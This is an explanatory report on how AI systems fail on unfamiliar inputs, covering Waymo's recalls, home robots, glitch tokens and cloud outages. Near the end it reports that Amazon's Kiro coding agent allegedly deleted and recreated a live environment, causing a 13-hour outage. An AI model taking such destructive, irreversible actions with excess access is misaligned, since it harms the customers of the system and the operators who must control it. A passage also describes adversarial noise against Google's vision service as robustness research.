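| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned works on six occasions | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | Restricted freeway driving again the next day |
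| June | No further entries in the filing | Chose a recall of 3,871 cars on 8 June, began updating them on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Sent out an update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" |
| 9 November | Three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed | |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways | Stopped freeway driving nationwide on 18 November and filed a new recall of 4,488 cars the next day |

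Waymo reported that the cars in the Phoenix incidents "did not recognize" the closure signs and drove past them. For the May incidents, it said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" had failed to recognise the roadworks. The company did not say how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

The "and/or" may be apt, because the two faults are hard to separate in this kind of software. A driving system commonly compares many possible paths, gives each one a penalty for every risk it involves, and takes the path with the lowest total. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 10 for braking hard in front of a fast-moving lorry and 20 for driving into a construction zone. If the software estimates only a 30% probability that the area behind the cones is a construction zone, the expected penalty for going there is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so it chooses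 the gap between the cones. It would brake instead if the probability were 60% or if the penalty for construction zones were 40, since either change would raise the expected penalty to 12. An engineer could therefore describe the same mistake as weak recognition or as bad priorities.

Waymo reported that its June remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a more appropriate priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down before the car has confirmed that it is in a zone makes a mistake less harmful. Waymo also made better use of information about planned roadworks, so that a car could avoid a closure even if it would have misread the signs, and made more help from remote staff available to cars that entered a zone anyway. In a statement reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter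 Freeway Construction Zones*, the company described the matter as "an area of improvement".

By October, cars were again driving in closed lanes. Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that recognition was still a large part of the problem. Three days after Waymo's update of 6 November, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones.

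These events were hardly unforeseen in the everyday sense. A year earlier, Waymo's own researchers had included difficult construction zones among the rare events they searched for in its driving logs, as Xu and colleagues described. But road works take an enormous number of forms, because crews can arrange cones, signs, lorries and barriers differently every night. A system that has encountered thousands of examples can still misread a new layout.

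The dates also illustrate how a fleet repeats an error. The two filings list at least 24 events, 15 of them on just three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Human drivers who follow one another into a closed lane do so partly because they copy the car in front, but cars with identical software can repeat an error without copying each other. Passengers can do little when this happens. In the CBS News report *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a Bay Area couple described their Waymo speeding through a construction zone with police following.

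Another kind of encounter was among the events that finally led to the ban. On California's freeways, the Highway Patrol sometimes holds traffic back by driving slowly from side to side across all the lanes with lights flashing, usually so that crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. Officers call this a traffic break. Rivers recounts that a Waymo caught behind one tried to overtake and went briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, remembers being confused by traffic breaks after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police car anyway.

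Nothing published so far shows whether the Waymo software failed to identify the patrol car, gave too much weight to making progress, or lacked any behaviour for police who control traffic by weaving. The June update may not have helped, because it improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and police can start a traffic break on any stretch of freeway.

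Accounts of these last few days differ. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said three cars entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame "on separate occasions". According to the recall report, three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. These could well be the same three cars at different times that day. Rivers dates the attempt to pass the police to the day after the construction incident, which would be 10 November, the day before the ban.

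The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering areas where people were working. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo replied that none of the closed-lane events covered by the November recall had led to a collision or injury. A spokesperson quoted by Wilkins described the recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The company also points to its overall record, which Rivers reports as 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

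The absence of collisions is good news, but eleven events are too few to establish that such entries are safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The overall crash record doesn't settle the DMV's question either, because a car can be safer than a human driver across all its miles and still be unusually dangerous to the few people who work behind cones at night.

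As a temporary remedy, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways, which in effect shrinks their operational design domain (ODD). This restriction works reliably while it lasts because it doesn't depend on a car recognising anything, but it doesn't fix the original weakness.

### A flood that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and drove on. The water was impassable, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The defect applied to faster roads generally, where a car "may slow but not stop" for such water. The recall covered all 3,791 driverless vehicles in the fleet.

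This is the clearest example of a car that detected a hazard but lacked a suitable response. A car should generally slow down when it is uncertain, and for many hazards this helps even if the car has misjudged them, because a slower collision does less damage. But deep water can make a car lose control even at low speed, so the only safe choice is to stay out of it.

Waymo did not explain why its software would slow but not stop on faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping there is risky, since traffic behind may not expect it. If so, the fault would lie partly in the software giving less weight to an uncertain flood than to the familiar danger of being hit from behind. Stopping can also cause other problems. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, stationary Waymo cars blocked junctions.

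Waymo acted on the day of the incident, but again by narrowing the ODD. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA accepted this as an interim measure and told Waymo to file an amended report once it had a final remedy. Until then, the protection depends on forecasting where roads will flood. A burst water main on a dry day could still flood a road that the weather controls had left open.

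### An officer hidden from view

The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 concerned junctions where a person directs the traffic. Police do this when the lights fail or a big event fills the streets, and their gestures override the signals. As in the school bus case, the cars responded correctly at first. Citing NHTSA's notice, the Chinese news outlet 界面 reported in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) that a car that had stopped for an officer's gestures might move again and enter the junction without permission. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles with software that predated an update of 17 September.

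The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but that something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Neither account describes what the software computed at that moment, but together they suggest that the car followed the instruction to stop only while it could detect the officer.

If so, the software had recognised more than a detector trained for the standard nuScenes task could, since it had distinguished an officer from other pedestrians and obeyed a gesture. But it lacked a suitable response to losing sight of the officer. A human driver who sees a lorry pass in front of a police officer assumes that the officer is still there and still wants the traffic to wait. Uber's software in Tempe had a related weakness, since it lost its record of where Herzberg had been every time it changed her label. Tests that score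 each moment separately can miss such faults, because the car may identify the officer correctly in every frame where the officer is visible and go wrong only while the officer is hidden.

Waymo finished installing its update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall. A car that remembers an instruction must also work out when to stop obeying it. An officer may stop a car and then walk away, hand over to a colleague or leave once the traffic lights are working again, and a car that waits for that officer's signal would block the junction. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer and waves it through a red light. After an accident, that person may be a helpful passer-by, and most human drivers would probably follow their directions with some caution. But a car that obeyed anyone who waved would be easy to send into danger.

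## What goes wrong when robots work in unfamiliar homes?

Roads differ from place to place but share signs, lane markings and traffic laws, whereas homes have no standard for where the cutlery goes or which way a cupboard opens. In *机器人进家门？*, 辰聪 (2026) reports how the robotics founder Wang Qian describes an ordinary morning: the slippers have vanished, the dishes are dirty, a child's school bag is on the floor and the cat has knocked over a glass of water. By contrast, robots carry 23-kilogram boxes with a success rate above 94% at a Siemens factory in Nanjing, where people have fixed the size of the boxes, the workstations and the pace of work.

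Homes are also full of things that are hard to handle. A towel takes a new shape every time someone drops it, a drinking glass lets light through, which can cause errors in a depth camera's readings, and dishes in a full sink partly hide one another. *π0.5* (2025), an announcement by Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that develops models for robots, points out that a robot needs several kinds of knowledge at once. It has to grip a spoon by the handle and a plate by the edge, even if that spoon and plate are new to it, and put dirty clothes in the laundry basket, not on the bed.

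Unlike a car, a household robot has to touch the objects around it to do its job, so an error of a centimetre may be enough to knock over a glass.

### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model usually starts as a network that has learned to connect images with text. Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, so that it also outputs movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Physical Intelligence's model of the same name, which controls wheeled robots with two arms.

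When someone asks the robot to clean the bedroom, the model receives images from four cameras (one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist) and joint positions from other sensors. It uses these and the instruction to write a short subtask, such as "pick up the pillow". It then uses the subtask, the joint positions and three of the camera images to produce one second of movement, as 50 consecutive sets of 18 or 19 target values for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. Simple controllers then drive the motors towards those targets.

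The first two stages can be written as a product of probabilities:

p(subtask and movement | images, instruction) = p(subtask | images, instruction) × p(movement | images, subtask)

The owner's instruction doesn't appear in the last term, so the movement stage has no access to it. If the owner asks the robot to wipe up the spill and the model writes "pick up the plate", the robot will try to pick up the plate until the model writes a better subtask.

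The movement stage uses a method called flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement in ten steps. For example, a single joint might have a random starting value of 0.8 and a correct target of 0.3. If the network estimates the difference perfectly, at 0.5, and removes a tenth of it at each step, the value falls to 0.75, then 0.70, and reaches 0.30 after the tenth step. In an unfamiliar scene the estimate may be badly wrong, but the ten steps still produce a definite movement, and nothing in the output shows that the estimate was poor.

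Black and colleagues give examples of failures at each stage. When choosing subtasks, the model is easily distracted and may open and close a drawer several times while putting things away. When producing movements, it has trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and the robot's arm can hide the spill it is supposed to wipe.

The last stage offers little protection against these errors because the controllers follow the targets without collision detection. Controllers of this type push harder the further the arm is from its target. If the model has misjudged which way a cupboard opens, the arm may pull harder as the door resists, up to the limit of its motors. Other robots check for collisions or limit their force, so this is a weakness of one design, not of VLA models in general.

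### Tests in homes absent from the training data

π0.5 is meant to control mobile robots doing household chores, but only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of its training came from robots doing that work. Those examples came from about 400 hours of chores in about 100 homes. The rest came from other sources, including stationary robot arms, laboratory recordings and captioned images from the web.

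Black and colleagues then tested their robots in three real homes that were not in the data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, an item in a drawer and laundry in a basket, with ten trials of each task. The researchers report that the robots succeeded consistently in each home.

Their scoring gives partial credit. Four dishes are worth eight points, one for picking up each dish and one for placing it in the sink, so a robot that picked up all four and dropped them on the floor would score 50%. They also left out runs they cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes. Leaving them out is reasonable when comparing models, but an owner would count a breakdown halfway through the dishes as a failure.

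To test how the number of training homes affects performance, the researchers trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They used the same number of distinct examples for each version so that the amount of data would not affect the comparison. They then tested each version on four chores in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as a control model trained on data that included the test rooms.

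The control was tested only in familiar rooms, so its failures must have had other causes, such as a poor grip. Since the 104-location model did about as well, unfamiliar rooms probably added few failures. This is encouraging for covariate shift, but all four chores were in the training data, so it is little evidence about new chores. A hundred homes were not enough by themselves, because a model trained on the same 104 locations without the other data sources did significantly worse.

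Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, is meant to handle new chores as well as new rooms. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) concede in *π0.7* that earlier VLA models often struggled even with instructions from their own training data unless developers tuned them for the task. In addition to a written subtask, π0.7 can receive a picture from a separate world model showing what the scene should look like a moment later. For example, "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, but a picture can show the gripper around it.

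The training data also includes failures. People score the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes. The developers then prompt the trained model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. This lets them use recordings that would otherwise teach the robot to perform poorly.

Ai and colleagues report that the robot model π0.7 follows varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms absent from its training data. The model also folded a T-shirt using a type of robot for which the team had no laundry data. It matched expert human operators who were steering that robot through the task for the first time, though they would presumably improve with practice. For some new chores, the robot needed coaching. A person talked it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the team could then use the coaching data to train the model to do the job without help. The Decoder's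 *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the researchers describe the results as early signs of an ability to recombine skills.

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, ran the largest recent test in unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots running the company's Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 such homes. A version trained without Figure's dataset of recorded human behaviour completed only 9%, so the dataset seems to have made a large difference.

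Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, a much harder standard than partial credit. If a chore has four steps and a robot gets each one right 86.5% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish the chore in about 56% of trials (0.865⁴ ≈ 0.56). Figure's score is therefore not necessarily worse than a score of 80% or 90% for partial progress, but it is still low for an appliance. At that rate, a robot with three independent chores a day would finish all of them on about one day in six.

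The companies that made the models ran all these tests and chose the chores. The tests are better evidence than a promotional video because they have a scoring rule and a comparison model, but nobody outside the companies has confirmed the figures for homes. Physical Intelligence's own product also suggests that its models still need help with new places. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) introduces a service through which customers upload data from their own robots and tune a model on it. The company says its models greatly reduce the data and effort needed for a new task, environment or robot, so some of both is still needed. A business can collect such data in its own building, but few households would want to.

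### Robots that ignore the instruction

A robot can do well without its instructions on a benchmark like LIBERO-Plus, where the scene alone often reveals the task. In a home, the owner may want the scissors put in the drawer one day and the cutting board put in the sink the next, with the same objects on the kitchen counter both times, so the robot can't tell from the scene which task to do.

Black and colleagues designed a test to catch this shortcut. They placed five objects in front of the robot and asked it to move a particular one, which was further away than the other four. They estimated that a model unable to interpret the command would choose the right object about 20% of the time. One part of the test used familiar kinds of objects, such as tongs, cups and plates. The other part used a funnel, a pill bottle, two kinds of lighter and a pair of safety goggles, all from categories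 that were not in the training set.

Physical Intelligence published the results for the full model and for versions that lacked one source of training data. The table gives percentages.

| Training data | Familiar kinds: right object chosen | Familiar kinds: object put in the right place | New kinds: right object chosen | New kinds: object put in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
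| No web images and text | 86 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74 | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| No data from stationary arms in other homes | 66 | 57 | 33 | 31 |

Without the data from stationary arms, the model chose the right new object in only 33% of trials, not far above the rate it would get by ignoring the instruction. It still reached for things and picked them up, so a wrong choice in a single trial could easily have looked like the result of a misheard instruction. It takes many trials to see how little the instruction affected the model's choice.

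Leaving out the web data did not affect how well the model chose familiar objects, but it lowered the score on new ones from 94% to 80%. A likely reason is that the model had learned roughly what goggles and funnels look like from web pictures and captions, so these objects were not entirely new to it, even though no robot in the data had ever picked one up.

The full model's score on familiar objects averages a drawer task and a sink task, while its score on new objects comes from a drawer task alone, with only five objects. The higher score on new objects therefore doesn't mean that they were easier in general.

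A different kitchen also changes many things at once, whereas LIBERO-Plus usually changes one, and modest losses from separate changes can add up to a large one. In that benchmark, new lighting, a new background and moved or added objects each reduced the successes of Physical Intelligence's older model π0 by roughly 15% to 25%. If each change removed the same share of successes whether or not the others were present, π0 would succeed in about 50% of trials with all three changes (94.2 × 0.845 × 0.833 × 0.747 ≈ 50), and in about 8% if the camera were moved as well. The true figures could be higher or lower because changes can interact.

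A more recent benchmark suggests that newer models also do poorly on some unfamiliar tests. The original π0.5 scored 20.5% on MolmoSpaces, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. The figure comes from Multiverse Computing, which is not a neutral source, since its own compressed version of the model scored 30.8%. Still, 20.5% is far below the 94% in Physical Intelligence's drawer test, and the gap shows how much a robot's apparent robustness depends on who sets the tasks.

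### A contest in a Beijing apartment

In August 2026 Beijing held the second World Humanoid Robot Games, where outsiders could set the tasks. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports 666 teams and 21 contests based on real settings, such as factories, hotels and homes. In one contest, a robot had to set a microwave timer to five minutes and lost points if it was more than a minute off.

The household contest was new that year. Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, reports that 38 teams competed in a smart apartment for up to 300 points: 75 for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes and 125 for washing and hanging up laundry. At some point a voice announced a parcel, and the robot had to stop its chore, bring the parcel in and then resume the chore where it had left off. Judges deducted points for collisions and dropped objects.

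If a person intervened, the organisers treated the whole run as remote control and halved its weight, so a perfect run with one intervention was worth 150 points, less than an autonomous run that earned 151. This rule is unusually good at separating a robot's abilities from its operators', a distinction few companies make in their videos. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten videos from robot makers and found that only three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing a robot acting autonomously. Five gave no indication either way.

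The contest was still an imperfect test of unfamiliar homes. Shortly before the event, 王, 高 and colleagues (2026) visited teams training in mock-ups of the contest scenes (*叠衣服做家务 人形机器人开启赛前冲刺训练 记者探营*). The parcel could arrive at an awkward moment, but a team that knew the rules could practise for it. The robots had 30 minutes for the chores and did not have to deal with a toddler or a dog.

According to 辰聪's commentary, some robots scratched a wardrobe and the casing of a washing machine in the apartment, and pulled off a door handle. 辰聪 adds that the same robots' work looks much more delicate in demonstration videos. The Beijing radio station 北京新闻广播 gave a more favorable account in *走入家庭场景机器人大赛* (2026), describing the robots' movements as steady and flowing, with room to improve in very complex unknown surroundings.

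Both accounts could be accurate, since 38 teams competed over three days and the commentary does not identify the robots responsible or count the incidents. Even a few incidents would matter. If every team had three full runs of 30 minutes, the robots worked for 57 hours in total, and three damaged items would mean roughly one for every 19 hours of work. At that rate, a robot that did an hour of chores a day would damage something about every three weeks. Most teams probably had fewer runs, which would make the rate higher.

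The causes are also unclear. A robot might pull off a handle because it misjudged how the door opened, because it lost track of its own hand, or because the handle was loose. Li Ziye, who ran the hotel contest, listed difficulties that also apply to homes: untidy spaces, soft goods that change shape, loads that are hard to balance, and a series of tasks long enough to expose any instability. Errors again compound over such a series, since a basket badly placed early on makes each later step harder.

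### NEO and its remote operators

NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, may be the first widely sold humanoid home robot. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. 1X took 10,000 orders in five days in October 2025, according to 辰聪.

Accounts of NEO's delivery differ. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected the robot to reach American homes by the end of the year. By late September, 辰聪 reported that deliveries had slipped to the first quarter of 2027. A month later, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described it as already on sale, which does not mean that many customers have one. There is therefore no public record yet of how NEO performs in many ordinary homes.

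NEO will not work fully autonomously at first. Mielnik expects operators to steer it, and Компьютерра says they wear virtual-reality headsets. 辰聪 complains that NEO's product page is vague about this "expert mode", and cites online reports that a 1X employee takes over for chores the robot hasn't learned. None of these accounts gives the share of chores that would need an operator. Without that number, a customer who finds the dishes clean can't tell whether the robot or a person managed the unfamiliar kitchen.

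The arrangement gives the robot a way to handle an unfamiliar chore, and each takeover produces a recording of how to do that chore in that home, which is the data the robot lacked. 辰聪 observes that the customer in effect both pays for the robot and helps to train it. The customer also loses some privacy, because a stranger can look around the living room.

Operators are too slow for some problems, such as a glass that is already slipping. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) explains that NEO has to rely on its hands in such cases, using their touch sensors and ability to control their force. Such hands may save a glass that the robot has gripped too loosely, but they won't help if the robot has mistaken the glass for rubbish.

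## How do unexpected inputs break cloud services?

A cloud service is software that a company runs on remote machines and that customers reach over the internet. AI can be the product itself, such as an image-recognition service, a transcription service, a chatbot or a model that screens users' posts for a website. AI can also help run the infrastructure. Learned models filter traffic, forecast how many servers will be needed the next day and help engineers find faults, and AI agents now make changes to live systems themselves.

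In the first role, unexpected inputs come mostly from customers and usually cause a wrong answer. In the second, they often come from the provider's own systems and can take down the whole service.

### Wrong answers that look normal

A hosted model that misreads its input usually returns an answer in the right format, at the normal speed and without an error code. Engineers call this a silent failure. Cloud monitoring tools mainly count errors and delays, so they do not detect it. Such failures are harder to notice than a home robot's physical mistakes, such as knocking over a glass, which people nearby can hear.

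In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) made a then fairly new image-labelling service fail by adding noise to 100 photographs. They set a random share of the pixel values to the lowest or highest possible value, which looks like a sprinkling of salt and pepper. They raised the share by five percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels. This took 14.25% on average and never more than 35%, although people could still recognise the objects.

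Adding noise to images changed the labels the service gave them. A teapot became "Biology" and an airplane became "Bird". The service's top label for a photograph of an antelope was "Mammal", with 92% confidence. With 10% noise added, the top label was "Ecosystem", with 84% confidence. That confidence was still high, so a program that received the second answer would have had little reason to doubt it.

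The researchers presented their method as an attack, but the noise was random, and faulty sensors and poor transmission can produce the same kind. When they ran the noisy pictures through a filter that repairs pixels using their neighbours before sending them to the service, it returned mostly the original labels. The filter takes little computation and needs no retraining, but engineers have to know which kind of noise to expect. The test is nearly ten years old, so it is evidence of how such services can fail but not of how Google's present one performs.

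The inputs customers send also change over time. Suppose a moderation model classifies 98% of ordinary posts correctly but only 70% of posts in a new slang. If the slang grows from 5% to 30% of all posts, overall accuracy falls from 96.6% to 89.6%, even though the model hasn't changed. The provider can't measure this drop directly, because live requests aren't labelled with the correct answers. It can watch indirect signs, such as the share of posts the model flags, but a rise might mean either that the model has become less accurate or that people are posting more abuse.

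When a provider replaces a hosted model with a newer version, a customer's application may start receiving different answers to the same requests, even though the customer's code has not changed.

### Punctuation and glitch tokens

Language models can give different answers to inputs that mean the same thing. Developers usually put a user's question into a template that contains instructions and a few worked examples, separated by punctuation. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the examples can shift a model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites earlier research in which changes to spacing, separators and capitalization moved accuracy by up to 76 points on some models. It also cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than the less capable GPT-3.5, but still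 affected by it.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) gives a broader picture than those extreme cases. It covers 140,000 answers by four models to seven kinds of task, with five wrappers around the questions. Its index is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across the wrappers, so a model that scores 80% with the best and 65% with the worst has an index of 15 points. The gap differed sharply between models, and much of it came from answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. Such failures are better than wrong answers that do parse, because a program that can't read an answer can report an error.

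Some individual strings cause trouble in any format. Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. Each token in the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary has a list of numbers that the model learns in training. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging pieces that often occur side by side in a sample of text. If a string is common in that sample but almost absent from the model's training data, it gets a token, but training barely adjusts that token's numbers. The token is then close to an unfamiliar input for the model.

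Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found a set of these "glitch tokens" in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Many of them made the output vary between runs that should have been identical. A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced some of the strings, such as "quickShipAvailable", to the code of shopping websites, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" to a Reddit username. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT, but the tokens still caused strange behaviour in OpenAI's developer playground.

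Newer models also mishandle some entries in their own vocabularies. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, by asking each model to repeat the entry, spell it and count its characters. Depending on the model, between 11.9% and 19.5% of entries failed at least one test. Repetition is probably the fairer test, because language models are bad at counting letters, and between 6.8% and 9.6% of entries failed it. Larger models did better. Two versions of Llama 3.1 share a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, of which 17.2% failed at least one test in the smaller model and 12.4% in the larger.

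These are shares of the vocabulary. Glitch tokens are probably rare in ordinary text, and some entries are fragments of characters that nobody could type alone. But when one does appear, a model can give a very fluent wrong answer. Asked about "fortawesome", one model described a game about building forts. When the word was split with a space, it correctly described a library of icons. Tang and colleagues also tested five models, with 2,000 glitch tokens each, on three practical tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly, and completing a name in computer code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens.

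A developer can remove a glitch token by deleting the merging rule that creates it, but this can break other tokens. In Qwen3.8, deleting the rule for the glitch token "rastructure" also breaks "Infrastructure", which the model had handled correctly, because the tokenizer needs the same rule to build it. When the researchers deleted the rules for all the glitch tokens at once, they fixed about 12,000 tokens and broke about 14,000 others. Their own method leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces any glitch token in a request with an equivalent series of normal tokens. This repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average and didn't affect normal ones, though the developer has to rebuild the list of replacements whenever the model changes.

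### A short story in reply to three dashes

In July 2026, users noticed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered a message of three dashes with a short story or technical document. A post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), reports on 1,369 test requests that Claude ran and analysed under the blogger's direction.

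In Markdown, a simple system for formatting text, three dashes mark a break between sections. When the message was one or two dashes, which have no such meaning, the model sensibly replied that it looked empty. The model most likely treated the three dashes as part of an unfinished document and continued it. Another test supports this explanation. When the message was the start of a file header ending in the word "post", some replies began with "_id" or "_title", as if to complete "post_id" or "post_title". But when the message was a sentence of plain prose that stopped in the middle of a word, the model pointed out in all 12 trials that it seemed cut off.

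Ten identical requests containing dashes produced replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens, and every reply ended with the normal signal for a finished answer. If a customer's software had sent the dashes by mistake, perhaps from an empty form, the customer could have paid for thousands of tokens of unwanted text without seeing an error.

Most chatbots probably avoided the fault because their developers add a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. On Anthropic's own service, the model responded to three dashes with documents in 7 to 10 out of 12 trials when there was no system prompt. When it was told in a system prompt that it was chatting with a user, it wrote none in 24 trials. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it still wrote documents in 9 of 12. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

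The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes a similar fault after the words "see the below" and a dash. Several readers could not reproduce it in Claude's own app, and one who had done so earlier no longer could. Others still triggered it by sending requests directly to the model. A customer who tests such a fault once in the app and gets a normal reply therefore learns little about what their own software will receive.

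### The file that stopped Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs servers that relay traffic between many websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score every request for signs that it comes from a program rather than a person. Website owners use the scores to decide which bots to let in.

Cloudflare's bot-detection model relies on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. People who run bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes to keep up with the drift and sends it to all its machines. On 18 November 2025, this process spread a faulty file across the network. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025), published the same day, gives an unusually detailed account.

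At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in the database that produces the feature file, so that users could see details of some underlying tables they could already use. The query that built the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. This had caused no problems before, because the query returned columns from only one database. After the change, it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, which filled the file with duplicate features.

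The software that reads the file sets aside memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so that the model was using. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, so its account doesn't fully explain how the file passed 200. When the program checked the number of features, it got an error that its programmers had not written code to handle, and it crashed. Visitors to websites that depended on it saw an error page.

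At Cloudflare, the unexpected input reached the ordinary code around the learned model. That code contained a fixed limit and relied on an old assumption about what a query would return. Nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that the model itself had misjudged any requests before the file changed. Visitors' requests that morning were of a familiar kind, so a detector for unfamiliar web traffic would not have caught the problem. Waymo's school-bus fault similarly came from a rule that worked until another part of the same system changed its input.

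Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that passes traffic along, and the same file made the old and new versions fail in different ways. The new version crashed, which did more obvious harm but was impossible to overlook. The old version kept running but silently gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would then have turned away many real visitors, while websites that ignored it were unaffected.

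An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline. Finding the cause took about two hours. Engineers were updating the database cluster one part at a time, and the file came out wrong only when the query ran on an updated part. Every five minutes, the network could receive a good file and recover, or a bad one and fail again. Releasing a change gradually usually limits the damage, but here it made the symptoms look like an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on other companies' machines, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team took this as a further sign of an attack.

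By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files. By 14:30 they had sent out an older, correct file, and most traffic was flowing again. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

The outage also created unusual inputs. Debugging systems that attach extra information to unexpected errors used so much computing power that they slowed the network. Once the file was fixed, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30. A demand-forecasting model trained on ordinary days would have had few examples of such a rush.

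Among other changes, Cloudflare said it would check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks user input. Engineers have long known not to trust input from outside, but it's easy to make an exception for a file from another team at the same company.

### An agent that deleted a live system

People made the change that caused the trouble at Cloudflare, but in December 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to them, the agent decided it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage that mainly affected China.

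In a public reply, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026), Amazon blames the interruption on "misconfigured access controls", which it classes as user error, and argues that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also calls the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident "entirely false". Three weeks later, according to the newsletter Last Week in AWS, the company published another correction of the Financial Times, about AI and incidents at Amazon.com.

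The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Someone had given the agent too much access, and the agent used it to take a drastic step. Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro was involved, and Engadget quotes the company calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same system, but most experienced engineers would hesitate before deleting something customers were using. On a test system, deleting everything and starting again is often the quickest way to clear a fault. An agent that has learned from many such cases might do the same on a live system, where the commands look similar but the consequences are much worse. Whether this happened with Kiro is a guess, because Amazon's reply doesn't describe the task or the agent's reasoning. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live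 systems, which suggests that it considered the missing human check part of the problem.

### Why so many customers fail together

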